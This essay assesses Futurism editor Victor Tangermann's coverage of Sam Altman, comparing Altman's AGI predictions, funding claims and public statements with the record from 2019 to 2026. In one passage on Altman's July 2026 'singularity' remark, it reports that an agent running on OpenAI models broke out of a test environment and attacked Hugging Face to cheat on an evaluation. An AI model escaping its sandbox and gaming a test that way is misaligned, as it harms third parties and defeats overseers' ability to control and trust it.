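# Victor Tangermann on Sam Altman's Public Statements and Credibility

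## Tangermann, Futurism and OpenAI before ChatGPT

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, an online technology and science news site. He writes often about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of this coverage relates to Altman's credibility, meaning how accurate and consistent his public statements are and whether they simply follow his interests. Altman has made very large claims about human-level AI, its dangers, and the money and hardware it needs, and investors have put billions of dollars behind them. Tangermann repeatedly argues that these claims change with what suits Altman at the time.

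### Tangermann and his site

Tangermann has worked at Futurism since 2017, and his job has come to include design, writing and, increasingly, editing. He has long been interested in space exploration and advanced transport. His Futurism staff biography also lists two subjects that cover Altman, the effects of generative AI on society and democratic institutions and "the vagaries of tech leadership."

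Futurism grew out of a Reddit page and dates from 2014, according to Press Gazette's *Recurrent buys Futurism* (2021). Singularity University, a Google-backed technology company, bought it in 2019 and sold it to the media group Recurrent Ventures in July 2021. The second sale probably influenced the tone of its later coverage. Jon Christian, then the managing editor, told The Daily Beast that the site would "loosen the collar" and become "a little less risk-averse in terms of voice." On Futurism's *About Us* page, the staff describe their perspective as "gimlet-eyed" and most of their output as news, with an occasional opinion piece. They also state that Recurrent does not interfere in editorial decisions. Advertising supports the site, so Futurism has a commercial interest in headlines that draw clicks, which is relevant alongside Altman's own interests.

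Tangermann's pieces on Altman take about three or four minutes to read. In a typical one, he relays something Altman said to somebody else under a pointed headline, and comments on what Altman stands to gain from it or how it fits with what Altman said before. *OpenAI CEO Predicted AI Would Either End the World* (2023) draws on remarks Altman made to The New York Times in 2019. Readers see the verdict before any of Altman's words, in the tag above the headline ("Well, That's Convenient") and a borrowed quotation below it ("In a single conversation, he is both sides of the debate club").

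Some headlines make stronger claims than the text they introduce. The headline of Tangermann's *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (2026) adds that Altman "Argues They Shouldn't Own Computers." In Futurism's narrower one-line summary, Altman thinks it makes no sense for people to run AI models at home on their own machines, which doesn't imply that they shouldn't own computers. Tangermann published *Panicked Sam Altman Reverses Position as Walls Close In* (2026) five days later, and had published *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (2026) in August of that year. "Panicked" and "rattled" describe Altman's state of mind, for which a public remark is weak evidence.

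Altman talks to many interviewers, and a writer who compares his remarks can catch a reversal that each interviewer missed. But a writer working from someone else's interview cannot ask Altman what he meant, and readers see only the sentences the writer picked.

Tangermann is not the only Futurism writer with this style. His colleague Noor Al-Sibai wrote about Altman's remark to Forbes that he could imagine human-level AI breaking capitalism, and concluded that confusion was the most rational response. *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath* (Landymore, 2026) relayed insiders' harsh opinions of Altman's character, which is a separate matter from whether his public statements are accurate. Christian, who edits and assigns stories, writes in his Futurism biography that he often collaborates on reporting and commentary published under colleagues' bylines. A Futurism byline therefore identifies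 the responsible writer but does not prove that the writer chose every phrase.

### AGI and superintelligence

Most of the claims at issue concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and definitions differ in substance. In the Fortune article *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Jeremy Kahn (2019) described technology that excels at a wide range of unlike tasks, as people do, in contrast to programs that can only play chess or recognize faces. That same week, OpenAI (2019) set a much higher standard, requiring a system that masters a field "to the world-expert level" and masters more fields than any one human. OpenAI has also used an economic standard, which Gizmodo quoted as a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." In the 2023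 article, Tangermann treated AGI as a hypothetical future point at which machines can complete intellectual tasks at a human level or higher.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Quartz defines it more briefly as a hypothetical AI "cleverer than all humans." In 2019, OpenAI compared AGI to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. That description already leans toward superintelligence, since no living person would meet it. These differences matter when someone announces that AGI is close, because a system that did most paid work competently would meet the economic standard but still fall well short of world-expert mastery in many fields at once.

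### A nonprofit with a capped-profit arm

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Its stated goal was to develop AI to benefit humanity without having to earn a financial return. In early 2019, Altman stepped down as president of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, to become OpenAI's chief executive.

By then the research cost more than the founders had planned for. Much of the money went on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. Salaries were also high. Kahn reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a new company that would take money from investors under what it called a "capped-profit" structure.

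OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times the sum invested, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million stake, on which the cap would take effect only after the investor had received $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds and negotiated them with each investor. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits.

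The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

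Critics dismissed the cap as cosmetic. Vice sarcastically called the limits "extremely modest" and described OpenAI as now existing in part to enrich venture capitalists. OpenAI answered that AGI, if it came, would be worth orders of magnitude more than the company owed its backers, so most of the value would still reach the nonprofit. The dispute depends on whether one believes in AGI on that scale. Very few companies ever approach a hundredfold return, so the cap would seem to limit almost nothing to anyone who doubted that OpenAI would build AGI.

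### "We have no idea"

In May 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Altman before an audience in San Francisco and asked how OpenAI would make money, whether by licensing its technology or by tailoring algorithms for paying clients. *AI Generated Business*, Brian Merchant's (2024) report for the AI Now Institute, quotes his reply. "The honest answer is that we have no idea," Altman said. He said OpenAI had never earned any revenue and had no current plans to. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to work out how to earn them a return. The audience laughed. Altman conceded that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about startups, but insisted, "it is what I actually believe is gonna happen."

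The remark matched the company's written position, though it could easily be taken as flippant. In the March announcement, OpenAI had said of its way of earning a return, "we hope to figure that out only once we've created safe AGI." Altman was saying in plainer words what investors could already have read. Merchant, a critic of the company, sees no reason to doubt that he was answering seriously.

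The part about revenue plans was soon out of date. On July 22, about two months after the interview, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment and a partnership to build computing systems for AGI. The same day, OpenAI said that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Licensing was one of the two options Loizos had put to Altman in May. The public statements of 2019 don't show whether the plan took shape after the interview or Altman left out an idea that was already under discussion.

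Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that Microsoft now owned a "significant but not majority" share of the for-profit company and had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used. Microsoft was also to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so some of the billion dollars would likely return to it as payment for computing. That October, Altman stressed that the investment was cash and not credit for cloud services, as Jonathan Vanian (2019) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*. Altman also said that a billion would not be nearly enough, and that OpenAI would probably need more than any nonprofit had ever raised. For comparison, Vanian noted that the charity United Way took in $4.6 billion a year.

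OpenAI had revenue well before it had an AGI to ask for advice, so Altman's 2019 forecast had the order of events wrong. In July 2019 the company had described building a product as the obvious way to cover its costs, but had rejected it as a change of focus. Five years later, with ChatGPT on the market, Merchant put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $3.4 billion. The error should have pleased Altman's investors, since revenue came earlier than he had forecast.

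### Why outsiders could not check the claims

Altman's central claim in 2019 was that if OpenAI built AGI, the returns would be enormous. Nobody could have shown then that this was false, because supporters could answer any poor quarterly result or failed product by saying that AGI had not arrived yet. In *Is ChatGPT a 'virus that has been released into the wild'?*, a TechCrunch article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Loizos later recalled Altman telling her that OpenAI could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe." In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal from a given point could ever reach, so the phrase amounts to all the value there will ever be.

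It was just as unclear when AGI would arrive. In her 2019 article on the interview, which Mind Matters' *#2 Computers Can Be As Smart As Humans If We Crowdfund Them!* quotes at length, Loizos noted that AGI did not exist and that even top researchers were far from clear about when it might. Vanian reported that several experts believed it was decades away or more. Karen Hao (2020), however, found in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that half of OpenAI's employees thought AGI likely within 15 years. Employees voted on the date every year, mostly as a way to bond, and their estimates varied widely. Even if taken at face value, the estimates gave outsiders nothing to check until the mid-2030s.

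Much of the evidence that might have helped was private. OpenAI declined to tell Kahn the multiple at which it had capped Microsoft's profits. Altman told Loizos that the company would have to stop releasing some of its research because the work was so powerful. That may have been a sincere precaution, but it also meant the public had to rely on the word of the people raising money for the technology that it was powerful. The company later reserved the most important judgment for its own board, which Gizmodo reported would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI.

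Merchant argues that talk of AGI served OpenAI in place of a business plan. It gave investors and recruits a reason to commit before there was anything to sell, at a time when low interest rates had made them used to betting on scale. He traces the habit to OpenAI's founding, citing a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build advanced AI first. His account of how the claims were useful is fair, but it is less useful for judging whether they were true, because a founder who really expected AGI would have made the same pitch.

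The skeptics' claims at the time were hardly better supported. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project" in his interview with Kahn. On Mind Matters, a site whose publisher defends the idea that human minds are exceptional, Eric Holloway compared Altman's promise to a perpetual motion machine and argued that systems like OpenAI's only recombine their training data and create nothing. Later systems have made that position very hard to defend. Altman told Vanian's audience that working out how to make software learn was like "figuring out how to go to the moon." He did have some results to point to in 2019, including software that had beaten a top team at the video game Dota 2, though nobody could say how much progress toward AGI that win represented.

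### Futurism's coverage before 2023

Futurism did write about OpenAI in these years. In a playful item without a byline, apparently from 2019, the staff ran Musk's tweets through a text generator based on OpenAI's technology to see what nonsense came out. In early 2022, Sutskever suggested that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious," and Al-Sibai collected other researchers' angry replies in *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*.

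No article about OpenAI or Altman from 2019 to 2022 is known to carry Tangermann's byline. Live Forever Club's *Victor Tangermann*, a partial list of his work, includes a May 2020 piece about a brain implant that let blind people see the shapes of letters. But a longevity site would tend to collect his medical stories, so the list is weak evidence of what else he was writing. His earliest known article on Altman, tagged "Well, That's Convenient," dates from 2023 and discusses Altman's 2019 remarks after ChatGPT had made Altman famous. It is unknown whether Tangermann doubted Altman's claims, or even noticed them, when Altman first made them.

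## 2023: warnings and reassurances that suited the moment

Tangermann's first known article on Altman appeared in spring 2023. More than 1,100 researchers and executives, including Musk, had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to work on AI more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Others wanted to go further, and Tangermann quoted a call to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In Tangermann's view, Altman treated such fears as both rational and completely overblown.

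### The argument from convenience

Tangermann contrasted Altman's 2023 comments with those from 2019, when Altman likened OpenAI to the Manhattan Project and told The New York Times that AGI might bring enormous wealth or catastrophe. By 2023, ChatGPT had made OpenAI a great deal of money, and Altman told the same newspaper that the short-term hype was "totally out of control." Tangermann read this as a dismissal of the open letter and called it "a notably different tune." He wrote that Altman sometimes seems to predict "whatever's convenient at the moment," warning of danger when he wants hype and predicting safety when he wants less of it.

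The rest of the article is mostly about motive. Tangermann acknowledged that Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI's financial success, but argued that he had plenty to gain from reassuring investors that AGI would not bring down civilization. He also cited Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's longtime mentor, who said that Altman likes power. Tangermann ended by claiming that whether the technology wipes out humanity or saves it "doesn't seem to matter much to" Altman. Nothing in the article supports that claim, and Altman talks about the outcome a good deal in his quoted remarks.

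### What Altman told The New York Times

Both of Altman's remarks come from a profile by the reporter Cade Metz, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted. Metz had dinner with Altman in 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest its first billion dollars, and visited his ranch in 2023. He wrote that Altman's message "had not changed much since 2019," though his words were bolder. Tangermann left out this observation, which contradicts his argument that Altman changed his message.

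Altman's comparison of OpenAI to the Manhattan Project was largely about size. He called the bomb effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI" and said his company aspired to the same level of ambition. At the dinner where he made the comparison, he also predicted unheard-of prosperity and worried about disinformation, lost jobs and even the destruction of the world as people know it. In 2023 he again expressed both optimism and concern, saying that AI would help solve pressing problems and then worrying about what an authoritarian government might do with it.

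Metz used the remark about hype to show how Altman responds when people act as if he has nearly achieved his long-held vision. It was not a reply to the open letter, but Tangermann's misreading is understandable, because Metz had described the letter in the previous paragraph. The profile does give Tangermann some support elsewhere. Altman thought that effective altruists, whose movement had helped alert the industry to AI's dangers, exaggerated those dangers, and he expected a "very slow takeoff," meaning gradual progress. But he did not tell Metz that the letter's concerns were overblown.

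The supporting quotations are also weaker in context. The line below Tangermann's headline, which put Altman on both sides of the debate "in a single conversation," came from Kelly Sims, an investor who had advised OpenAI's board. Her description better fits a habitual hedger, since someone who fitted his forecasts to the moment would more likely give one side at a time. Graham offered two explanations for Altman working on something that wouldn't make him richer: people often do so once they have enough money, and Altman likes power. Tangermann reported both but put power first and added the word "likely" himself.

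### Long-term danger, short-term hype and money

Altman's two claims are compatible. A person can believe that AI may eventually threaten everyone and also that people overrate this year's chatbot, just as an investor in 1999 could have expected the internet to transform commerce and still thought internet shares were overpriced. Altman drew a similar distinction in an interview with StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter, saying that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" but that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. Shin (2023) included the remark in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, a Fortune collection of his warnings.

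This does not fully answer Tangermann, since a speaker who sincerely holds two beliefs can still stress whichever one benefits him. But Altman told Metz that he earned about $65,000 a year and held no stake in OpenAI, apart from a tiny slice of an old Y Combinator investment. If so, a rise in the company's value would hardly have enriched him. He still had reasons to want it to succeed, because his influence grew with it and it needed very large sums from investors. By January 2023 he had secured another $10 billion from Microsoft.

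But some of his statements were an odd way to calm investors, if that was his aim. He made the "lights-out" remark to a publication about venture capital. At an event in Abu Dhabi, he said that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that stock-market investors "would view very strangely."

### The warnings of May 2023

Tangermann's article implied that Altman now had reason to play down the danger because he had a popular product on the market. Within about two months, on May 16, Altman was emphasizing the danger to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He proposed a federal agency that, as Fox News (2023) reported, "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*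 (2023), he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. He also told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, the same length as the pause in the open letter.

Later that month, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June he said he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had already done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT.

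By then, the press was describing the opposite change in Altman. Shin's headline described 15 quotes as charting his "descent into sleepless panic," about two months after Tangermann had described him moving from alarm to calm. Neither account fits the dates of his statements well. Shin opened with Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies in the meantime. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* dates that remark to 2015, long before ChatGPT. In a February 2023 blog post, published before Tangermann's article, Altman had also warned that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with people's, "could cause grievous harm to the world."

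Shin's selection also made Altman sound gloomier than he was. She quoted him as saying some people "won't work for sure," but in the recording that WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* replayed, he had just said he did not expect most people to stop working. Tangermann and Shin could each find quotations to support a trend because Altman had been giving both warnings and reassurances for years.

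### What could count against the thesis

A defender of Tangermann's thesis could answer that the warnings were themselves promotion. A product that needs a government license sounds powerful, and licensing rules might burden small competitors more than OpenAI. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman with Ronan Farrow for The New Yorker, told WNYC Studios that asking for regulation turned out to be a "very good sales pitch," especially for recruiting scientists who were frightened of AI. These motives are plausible. But if alarm always counts as hype and calm as reassurance, nothing Altman said could count against the thesis, which would fit him whether he was sincere or cynical.

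Testing this claim would require deciding what Altman's interests were before looking at what he said. It would also help to compare his public and private statements. Marantz, citing national security officials from the Biden administration, said Altman often visited the White House, urged heavier regulation, and complained that the president's executive order on AI did not go far enough. So his private lobbying in that period matched his public testimony. This makes it less likely that the testimony was only for show, although he could have been lobbying for rules that would favor OpenAI.

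His next appearance before Congress supports Tangermann's case much better. In May 2025, under an administration far less interested in AI safety, Altman testified at a hearing about winning the AI race against China. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed the need to keep ill-considered regulations from slowing America down. He and three other technology executives called for a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described as "a notable shift in posture" for some of them, including Altman. In two years he went from proposing a licensing agency to warning against regulation, and each position suited the government of the day. He called for limits on AI again in 2026.

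Marantz said that Altman had redefined the alignment problem, which once meant keeping a superintelligence from harming humanity, to cover annoyances such as Instagram algorithms that tempt people to waste time. David Remnick, who interviewed Marantz and Farrow for WNYC Studios, had suggested that Altman might say research had made him less alarmed. Marantz replied that Altman had not argued this. Altman may have changed his mind, but if Marantz is right, Altman never explained what had happened to the original danger, and that is a fair reason to doubt him.

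Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified beside Altman in 2023, makes a narrower charge. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he writes that Altman often tries to change the narrative with hype when he is in trouble. This charge is easier to test than Tangermann's. A researcher could first list OpenAI's bad weeks, then check whether Altman made more grand predictions after them than at other times.

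### The dismissal and the inquiry

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave no examples and did not accuse him of misleading the public.

The dismissal lasted only days. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed their decision. On November 21, the company agreed to rehire Altman. A new board took over, and OpenAI promised an independent review. In his profile that spring, Metz had described the board's right to shut the technology down at any time as an "escape hatch" in case Altman's optimism proved wrong.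 After November, it was hard to believe a board could use it against the wishes of the staff and investors.

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for the review. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns.

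WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors distrusted Altman, but not that they were right to. WilmerHale also found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about Altman's public predictions, though people often cite it as proof that he misleads everyone. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the full report. Outsiders thus have only the company's own account of an inquiry into its chief executive.

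Futurism covered the dismissal and its aftermath, but no known article on them carries Tangermann's byline. Al-Sibai wrote the site's later account of why the board fired Altman. She pointed out that the board had been less than candid itself, because it didn't tell the staff or the press what it was doing.

### The insider accounts of 2026

Farrow and Marantz published their New Yorker investigation in April 2026, after speaking to more than 100 people with close connections to Altman. They also obtained memos that Sutskever compiled before the dismissal and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former head of safety at OpenAI who now runs its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

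Both reporters told WNYC Studios that they had found no single smoking gun. They described a pattern of incidents, some of them trivial. Colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a champion ping-pong player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke. Other allegations were serious, including that he had concealed some of his financial interests and had deceived board members and executives about the safety testing a product required. The allegation about his finances bears on his motive, since Metz's account of Altman's small stake in OpenAI came from Altman himself.

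In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar evidence under oath in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO*, reported for Futurism that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Murati said "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and "Not always" when asked whether she had found him candid by fall 2023. Murati, Sutskever and Amodei have all founded AI companies, and Musk owns one, so none is a neutral witness. But Sutskever wrote his memos while he was still at OpenAI, and Murati would have risked a perjury charge by lying.

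Most of this evidence concerns what Altman told colleagues in private. It is a reason to check his public claims more carefully, but it cannot show that any particular forecast was insincere. Some allegations do concern his public statements. Tech Brew reported the investigation's charge that he repeatedly put aside safety commitments he had championed in public. Landymore, covering the investigation for Futurism, wrote that, in these accounts, Altman used safety as a "bargaining chip" to win over worried engineers.

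The clearest example is from February 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let it use Anthropic's AI to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. According to Marantz, Altman said publicly that OpenAI stood with Anthropic while he was privately negotiating for the same military contract, which OpenAI then won. If this account is accurate, his public support left out negotiations that listeners would have wanted to know about.

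Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman tends to work out what the other person wants and present it as his own wish, and that he "often believes what he is saying in the moment." Farrow did not conclude that Altman was a villain. If Farrow is right, Altman's statements would be convenient, as Tangermann wrote, but not necessarily planned that way.

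## From 2024: predictions of AGI and the money to build it

In 2023 Tangermann mostly asked what Altman stood to gain from his predictions, but by late 2024 he was also asking whether they were specific enough to be proved wrong. That October, Altman said that AGI was "achievable with current hardware" during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Tangermann called this "a bold but largely meaningless claim" in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*.

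### What "current hardware" could mean

Tangermann had two main objections. The first was that AGI has no settled definition, which he said made it a "murky milestone." His own usage shows this, since in 2023 he had described AGI as AI at a human level or higher, but here he described it as the point at which AI surpasses humans. The second was that experts disagree about whether current methods can achieve AGI. He wrote that some expected it within years, others thought it would take most of a decade, and others believed machine learning was heading for a dead end, but he did not name any of these experts.

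Different evidence would answer each objection. Even if everyone agreed on a test for AGI, experts could still disagree about whether today's methods would ever pass it. People could also keep arguing about whether to call a system AGI after AI had improved enough to convince the experts who doubt those methods.

Tangermann also complained that Altman had not explained "current hardware." The phrase could mean the machines OpenAI already had, any number of the chips then on sale, or the same general kind of computer. Tangermann took the remark to suggest that OpenAI's current investments in infrastructure would produce AGI, which goes further than the words he quoted. On the loosest reading, Altman was saying only that nobody needs to invent a new kind of computer first. That claim is modest but still meaningful, because someone who expected AGI to need such an invention would reject it.

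Tangermann compared Altman to Elon Musk, who had promised that Tesla's existing hardware would let its cars drive themselves. Musk admitted in October 2024 that even the latest generation of that hardware might not be enough. In both cases, a chief executive said the hardware was ready while the software did not yet exist. But Musk's promise covered particular cars, so customers could eventually see that it had failed. Altman did not tie his promise to a product or date, which made it safer for him and less useful to anyone deciding whether to believe him.

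### The predictions in order

Altman had made his best-known forecast a month earlier, in a blog post called "The Intelligence Age." He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days," and added that it might take longer. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (Morris, 2024) puts 2,000 days at about five and a half years and 5,000 days at just under 14. Counting from September 2024, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038.

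Tangermann called the phrase "a hilariously vague metric." He left out "It is possible," which made the forecast sound firmer than it was, though he quoted the line about it taking longer. He had just described how much experts disagree, and a wide range is reasonable given that disagreement. But investors had to decide whether to invest long before anyone could show that the forecast was wrong.

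In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." He added that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year. Tangermann's colleague Al-Sibai wrote Futurism's article on this, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, which questioned what a "traditional" understanding might be and noted how well the claim suited a company asking for more money and computing power.

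On January 20, after rumors spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman asked his followers to cut their expectations "100x" and said, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, traced the rumors partly to teasers posted by OpenAI's own employees. The denial doesn't contradict Altman's earlier post, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't built. But he was calming excitement that he and his staff had helped to create. The next day he stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and linked it to building AGI in the United States.

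Altman made his most specific forecasts that June in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started," that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights," and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no models could do things that people cannot. He said AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" within another couple of years, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to beat people at almost everything by 2027, so Altman was not the most optimistic chief executive in the industry.

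In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," meaning the supposed point after which AI improves too fast for people to predict or follow. A week earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, said this was not the singularity because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

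By December 2026 Altman had stepped back from his July remark. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he now put humanity "on the eve of the singularity." His June 2025 post had said that "we are past the event horizon," the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. In that metaphor the singularity still lies ahead, so the June 2025 and December 2026 statements agree with each other but not with the July remark.

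| When | Prediction | Could anyone check it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | From 2030 at the earliest, and only with an agreed test | Open |
| Oct. 2024 | AGI achievable with current hardware | No, without a definition of either term | Undecidable as worded |
| Jan. 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Only if it builds AGI | Open |
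| Jan. 2025 | First agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Roughly | Largely borne out, mainly in programming |
| June 2025 | Systems with novel insights likely in 2026 | Yes | Correct |
| June 2025 | Robots doing real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027 | Yes | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | No agreed threshold | Altman himself retreated from it |

### What AI had done by December 2026

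The best evidence for Altman is OpenAI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The problem was whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found a proof in 88 hours, and that OpenAI published it on September 8. The computer-checked proof shows that solutions can "blow up," producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's models had also found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. Altman discussed both results with Stripe co-founder John Collison on Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*.

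The proof clearly satisfies Altman's forecast about novel insights, in the year he gave. It also comes close to meeting the test he described to Die Welt, about a year before his "couple of years" were up. Whether it fully meets that test depends on the word "cannot," because mathematicians' failure to solve the problem for decades doesn't prove that they never would have. Credit is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already made some progress toward a solution.

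Either way, the results are strong evidence against the most skeptical view Tangermann reported in 2024, because a technology that solves a Millennium Prize problem doesn't look like a dead end. The results also support the modest reading of "current hardware," since OpenAI got the proof by running a great many agents at once, without a new kind of computer. They can't show that the machines of October 2024 would have been enough, because OpenAI has since signed for enormous amounts of additional hardware.

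Tangermann's complaint about definitions still applies. OpenAI's economic standard covers most paid work, and a proof about fluids is weak evidence that a system can do accounting or nursing. In the same interview with Die Welt, Altman said he could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future," which would still fall short of "most." The same system might already count as superintelligent by a standard based on discovery. Better results could make this problem worse. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, if the singularity is gradual and daily life still feels normal during it, people can treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived.

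Altman was right about the direction of progress, and about 2026 in particular. Tangermann was right that the hardware claim was too vague to test, but he was less fair in presenting it as typical, because within a year Altman made forecasts with specific dates, and the first important one came true.

### The trillions

Tangermann's 2024 article also cited OpenAI's valuation, much of which depended on the promise of AGI, as a reason to doubt Altman. People were already ridiculing the sums involved. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking investors for a project to expand the world's supply of chips. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips and AI* quotes the report as saying that the project "could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion," according to one unnamed person.

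That caution soon disappeared. In *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, Daniel (2024) wrote that Altman "wants to raise up to $7 trillion," 13 times the previous year's global chip sales. The investor Sam Lessin dismissed the plan as "showmanship." Altman replied that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletters about why it would fail. Later accounts described the figure as the cost of a whole build-out rather than a sum Altman meant to raise. The figure is therefore poor evidence that he makes absurd promises, though he did not correct it in his reply.

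At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman himself predicted that OpenAI would soon spend "trillions of dollars" building data centers (Fortune, 2025). By November, the company had announced $1.4 trillion in computing commitments over eight years.

Tangermann took up these plans in three articles in 2026, though colleagues wrote much of Futurism's coverage of OpenAI's finances. That spring, he argued in *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* that the company was "between a rock and a hard place" because it could not easily justify its spending but might fall further behind its competitors without more compute. This is a better argument than his usual one about Altman's motives, because OpenAI would face this problem whether or not Altman was sincere.

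In April, Tangermann's *Why Does It Suddenly Feel Like OpenAI Is Melting Down Into Disaster?* described executives racing to contain a "financial bloodbath." He reported that in February OpenAI had cut its $1.4 trillion commitment "through 2030" by more than half, to $600 billion. But Fortune (2025) reported that the larger plan ran to 2033, and that HSBC analysts expected OpenAI's cloud and AI infrastructure costs to reach $792 billion by 2030. Compared with that estimate, $600 billion was a cut of about a quarter.

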